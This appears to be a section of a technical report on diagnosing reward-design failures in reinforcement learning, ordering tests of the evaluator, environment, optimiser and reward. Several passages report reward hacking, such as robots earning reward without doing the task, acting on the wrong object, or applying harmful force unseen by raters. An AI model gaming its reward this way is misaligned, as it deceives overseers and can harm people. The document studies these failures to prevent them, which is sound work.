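Watching the agent may not be enough to judge its behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated methods for writing rewards. Two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard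 to see on video, so a designer with a requirement about force has to measure it.

The simulator can also be wrong, in which case the reference policy may be safe only in the simulator. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) recommends running several simple hand-written policies before training, including one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that is known to be bad. If any of them produces an impossible result, such as a negative delay or more users served than exist, the designer should repair the simulator first. Bista also warns that a safety filter may change an action before the agent carries it out. The designer should therefore record the actions the agent actually carries out. Otherwise, the verdict may apply to a different policy from the one submitted.

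### The order of the tests

The designer should test the evaluator first, then the environment, the optimiser and finally the whole reward family.

The evaluator test comes first because the designer will use the evaluator to judge every later repair. Suppose the agent must spend half its time in region 1, the evaluator uses the faulty 51-step test, and the optimiser is the Q-learning program that never tries region 1. The evaluator correctly rejects every agent. If the designer repairs only the optimiser, the new agents alternate between regions 0 and 1, which is safe, but the evaluator measures 49.0% and rejects them too. The designer sees no improvement and may undo a good repair. Repairing the evaluator first also takes little compute, because the designer can re-evaluate the stored agents without retraining them.

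The environment comes next because neither training nor reward design can help if safe behaviour is impossible. A designer who already has a reference policy knows that the environment permits safe behaviour. Otherwise, a person can review some of the rejected agents. If one is safe, it becomes the reference policy, and the designer also learns that the evaluator raised a false alarm.

The designer tests the optimiser before the reward family because a run that fell short of the best return is not evidence against its reward. The designer can count the rewards that failed only after setting those runs aside.

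| Test | Outcome | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: submit the reference policy and an unsafe one | rejects the reference | the evaluator raises false alarms | whether the trained agents were safe |
| | accepts the reference, rejects the unsafe policy | the evaluator is right about these two | false alarms on other behaviour |
| | accepts both | the evaluator misses unsafe behaviour | nearly everything, since its "safe" verdicts mean little |
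| Environment: look for a safe policy or a certificate | safe policy | the environment is not the cause | the other three causes |
| | certificate | the environment is the cause | which requirement to change |
| | neither | nothing | all four causes |
| Optimiser: compare returns at every tested weight | reference scores higher | the optimiser fell short at that weight | whether the best policy there is safe |
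| | reference scores the same or lower | this reward does not single out the reference | whether another safe policy scores higher |
| Family: search all the weights | safe member | an untried reward could work | whether the optimiser will find the safe behaviour |
| | certificate | the reward family is the cause | which feature to add |
| | search impossible, many well-trained failures | safe members are rare, if the weights were random draws | a safe member that nobody has tried |

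The four versions of the monitoring problem come out as follows:

| Version | Reference policy | Verdict on it | Its return compared with the trained agent's | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 = 1/2, c2 = 0, 51-step test | alternate between 0 and 1 | unsafe | the same | evaluator |
| c1 = c2 = 0.6 | none, since the minimums add up to 120% | none | none | environment |
| c1 = 1/4, c2 = 0, Q-learning that never tries region 1 | alternate between 0 and 1 | safe | 0.75 against 0.5 | optimiser |
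| c1 = c2 = 1/3 | toss a coin in every region | safe | lower at all weights except 1 and 1, where every policy ties | reward |

The last row assumes a long test with a small tolerance, because the coin-tossing agent's shares vary a little around 1/3. It also assumes that the optimiser finds the best policy at each pair of weights.

### Reading the return and the verdict together

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, using rewards from models that estimated their progress from video. They compared true success with perceived success, the model's highest progress estimate. If perceived success was high and true success was low, they called the failure reward hacking, meaning that the robot earned reward without doing the task. If both were low, they called the failure signal-limited, because the reward was too flat or noisy to learn from.

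Most failures with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini were reward hacking, while more of the failures with SOLE-R1, which Schroeder and colleagues built as a reward model, were signal-limited. When they trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on videos of experts, reward hacking increased because that version gave too much credit to scenes that merely looked close to the goal.

A designer can read a sweep in the same way, using the reference policy to decide what counts as a high return.

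A signal-limited failure can come from the reward or the optimiser. A flat reward may still be highest for the finished task, in which case it is a safe member of the family and the optimiser failed to find its maximum. Noise may instead give some other behaviour the highest reward, and then the reward is at fault. Scoring a known successful run helps distinguish these cases. Even when the optimiser is at fault by definition, the easiest repair may be to change the reward so that it rises more steadily towards the goal.

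A hand-written unsafe policy can also test whether the reward function gives high reward to unsafe behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that nine of 67 trained humanoid robots earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training had simply produced strange policies, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned comparable rewards, so the reward function does give high reward to such behaviour. A natural walk might earn more, though, so this doesn't prove that the highest-reward policy is unnatural.

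The designer can also score the untrained agent's mistakes. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that sometimes act on the wrong object. The reward models gave most failed attempts low scores but scored wrong-object attempts higher than the competing attempts. Training then increased both successes and wrong-object mistakes. The usual checks did not reveal the problem, because the reward models could separate successes from failures and the success rate rose during training.

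### When no reference policy turns up

When a search finds no safe policy, the designer cannot tell from that result alone whether none exists or the search was too weak to find one. In a small environment, solving the linear programme answers the question. In a large one, the designer has several options, but each gives only a partial answer.

One test is to run a different agent's policy in the same environment. In the text version of Island Navigation, the small language models that Çağatan and Zhao trained mostly walked into the water. But GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, scored about 46, roughly the estimated maximum. The environment therefore permits safe behaviour, and the trained models' failure must have another cause.

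The designer can also test the evaluator on an invented log. For example, no agent can meet a requirement to spend 60% of the time in region 0, but the designer can write a log showing an agent that meets it. If the evaluator rejects this log, it is applying the wrong rule, whether or not the environment allows the behaviour.

The designer can relax the requirement until a safe policy appears, then tighten it in small steps to see roughly where the difficulty begins. Suppose a robot must stay upright 90% of the time and the best policy anyone has found manages 88%. The requirement may be impossible or just hard to meet, but the designer now knows to study the gap between 88% and 90%.

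Even if a reference policy exists, the agent may be unable to carry it out, because the policy relies on information the agent doesn't receive or because the agent's neural network is too small. The designer can check by training the agent to imitate the policy. If the agent can't do so even with many examples, changing the reward won't help, and the designer should look at the observations or the network.

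### When the causes differ between runs

As in the pit example, the runs in one sweep can fail for different reasons. They don't all need to be repaired, since one reward that works is enough. The best runs to repair are those where the reference policy scores higher than the trained agent, because some of those rewards may be safe members.

A reward, an optimiser and a set of observations can also fail only in combination. In one experiment in *FARL*, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and leave. Changing the learning algorithm and its settings raised completion from 20% to 100%, with the same observations, reward and method of exploration. In another experiment, a simulated hand learned to move an object using either 104 or 111 inputs. At first, the hand moved the object close to the target in 38% of attempts with 104 inputs and 60% with 111. After a change in training settings,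 both versions completed the whole task in over 90% of attempts, so it would have been a mistake to reject the smaller set after the first comparison.

To find out which part is failing, the designer can test each part alongside others that are known to work. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) does this for algorithms that learn from human demonstrations or preferences, using a set of small tasks. Each task tests one ability, is as simple as possible, and has a known true reward, so a failure points to a fault in the algorithm.

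Branching, one of the tasks designed by Freire and colleagues, tests exploration. The agent makes ten choices, each with two options, and gets a reward only if all ten are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. An algorithm that learns from preferences did worse on it than algorithms that could copy an expert. All three repairs the researchers tried helped on Branching, but adding a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour made the algorithm worse on two other tasks, probably because it explored too much.

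Another pair of tasks shows why one test isn't enough. In both, the agent can end the episode early or keep going, but it gains a point for every step in the first task and loses one for every step in the second. Two implementations of GAIL, an imitation algorithm, matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second. They were biased towards long episodes, which happened to be right in the first task, so a designer who used only that task would have mistaken the bias for skill.

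### When one repair reveals another fault

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide that an earlier section called by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*, describes six attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter language model to fix software bugs. Each repair led to another problem:

| Run | Main change | What went wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the model's outputs became identical within 30 steps |
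| 2 | a method that preserves randomness, and a small penalty for drifting from the original model | the reward remained sparse and noisy |
| 3 | stronger versions of both | the reward declined, which Verma traces to a bias in favour of long answers |
| 4 | a different way of averaging the loss, and partial credit in the reward | the model overfitted a small set of tasks |
| 5 | about 280 tasks | training collapsed at around steps 18 to 22 |
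| 6 | a learning rate that falls over time, with other stability settings | training was stable for 146 steps, but the model stopped improving |

Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for a model of this size. A designer who judged each change only by whether the model eventually succeeded would have rejected them all, although several worked as intended. It is better to predict a repair's specific effect beforehand, such as "the outputs will stay varied", and check for it.

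After each repair, the designer should go through the tests again from the start. This takes little work if the reference policy and the stored agents are still available. Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to interpret. Verma recommends doing so, but admits that run 2 changed several things at once and so can't show which change helped.

### When nobody can compute the best policy

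In a large system, every conclusion about the optimiser or the reward depends on the best policies found so far. If the best known safe policy earns 5 and the best known unsafe policy earns 9, someone may still find a safe policy that earns 10. Recording both figures for each reward, along with the training budget, helps the designer update them when new results come in.

Results can reverse with more training. In *FARL*'s key-and-door task, a designer who stopped at 75,000 steps would have kept the wrong design. The agent trained with that design left the room in 80% of attempts at that point, but in only 5% after 300,000 steps. With another design, the rate began at 8% and reached almost 100% by 150,000 steps.

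Showing that the reward favours harm is harder than showing that the optimiser fell short, because the claim that the reward favours harm covers every safe policy, including those nobody has tried. The designer can make that claim more plausible by starting the optimiser from several different safe policies and checking whether it moves away from all of them to get a higher return.

### Whether the optimiser is rarely at fault

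Verma writes that "the optimizer is rarely the problem" and lists six other causes to check before adjusting the training settings. Each has a quick test:

| Suspected cause | Verma's test |
|---|---|
| Data | Does the untrained model solve almost none or almost all of the tasks? |
| Reward | Does the training reward rise while performance on the real task falls? |
| Evaluation | Does performance on unseen tasks improve by more than random variation? |
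| Connections between software frameworks | Does the reward stay flat with no error message? |
| Infrastructure | Did a healthy run suddenly die? |
| Configuration | Did the run crash at once? |

The claim seems to conflict with experiments in which agents never discover the right behaviour. Much of the conflict arises because Verma uses "optimiser" more narrowly. By the broad definition here, the last three causes in the table are optimiser failures. Failure on a task that the untrained model almost never solves is often an optimiser failure too, because the model rarely produces a success to learn from.

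Verma also calls collapse, in which a model stops exploring, the most common way for a run to fail. Some of the recommended repairs change the algorithm. In the bug-fixing runs, for example, Verma blamed the first collapse on how the standard algorithm limits each update, and replaced that part. Even on the narrow definition, "rarely" looks too strong.

Verma recommends using reinforcement learning on tasks that the untrained model already solves about 20% to 80% of the time. This rules out most hard exploration problems before training begins, so someone who follows the advice should see fewer of them. The claim also comes from one practitioner's language model projects, mostly run on one or a few graphics processors, not from a count of failures across the field.

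Çağatan and Zhao's grid experiments are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem, because only Island Navigation was a clear optimiser failure.

Other fault lists also include exploration. *muPRL* (2024) compares its own list of faults in reinforcement learning programs, drawn from developers' posts, with an earlier list of 11 kinds. A badly set exploration rate is one of the six kinds that appear in both. These lists show that the fault occurs in practice, but not how often.

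Bista's textbook gives a first question for each kind of fault and leaves tuning the algorithm until last. For exploration, the questions include whether a random policy ever earns a positive reward and whether a hand-written expert can solve the task. Both Bista and Verma check the reward before changing the algorithm, while the procedure here tests the optimiser before judging the family. The two orders are compatible in practice, because comparing the reference policy's return with the agent's tests the optimiser and an individual reward at once, before the designer changes either. The designer judges the whole family only after that comparison.

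This report also defines an environment failure differently from *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints to stop an agent exploiting a bug. The paper recommends revising the reward in the first case and the environment in the second, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. In this report, the environment is the cause only when it permits no safe behaviour. If an agent exploits a bug because doing so earns more reward than safe play, that counts as a reward failure, even though fixing the bug may be the best repair.

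### What the wrong repair costs

| Actual cause | Wrong repair | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | keep changing the reward | safe agents thrown away, and a search for whatever the evaluator happens to pass |
| Environment | train longer or try more rewards | wasted computing, with no safe agent at the end |
| Optimiser | redesign the reward | a sound reward thrown away |
| Optimiser | relax the requirement | unsafe behaviour accepted without need |
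| Reward | strengthen the optimiser | an agent that does harm more reliably |
| Optimiser or reward | loosen the evaluator | an unsafe agent that passes |

Redesigning the reward is often the default. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed research on self-driving cars and reported how researchers had chosen the rewards in eight publications, based on their own accounts. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. A reward tuned this way can compensate for a weakness in one algorithm, and may then have a different effect when someone improves that algorithm.

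Repeatedly redesigning the reward can also use a lot of computing. In *FARL*'s key-and-door task, Eureka, a system that searches for better rewards, used 85 million training steps. Its agent picked up the key in 88% of attempts and opened the door in 85%, but never left the room. *FARL*'s own system, which could also change the observations and the learning algorithm, used 82 million steps and produced an agent that always finished the task. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that Eureka's rewards were sound. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from repeated redesign, probably because most revisions only adjust the weights of existing terms.

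Strengthening the optimiser under a bad reward is more dangerous. Bista gives an invented example of a program that divides a company's network traffic between two links. Under heavy load, the existing rule-based controller has a reward of 14.2 and a 95th-percentile delay of 19.5 milliseconds. The trained controller has a higher reward, 18.7, but its 95th-percentile delay is 31.8 milliseconds, which breaks the service agreement. The reward gives too little weight to long delays, so training for longer would be the wrong fix. Retraining with a stronger limit on delay lowers the 95th-percentile delay to 18.7 milliseconds, with a reward of 16.4.

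When the tests can't show whether the optimiser or the reward is at fault, a stronger optimiser is still worth trying in a simulator where the agent can do no damage. If the agent becomes safe, the stronger optimiser is probably the fix. If the agent's return rises but it remains unsafe, the designer has better evidence that the reward is at fault, and should not use the stronger agent outside the simulator.
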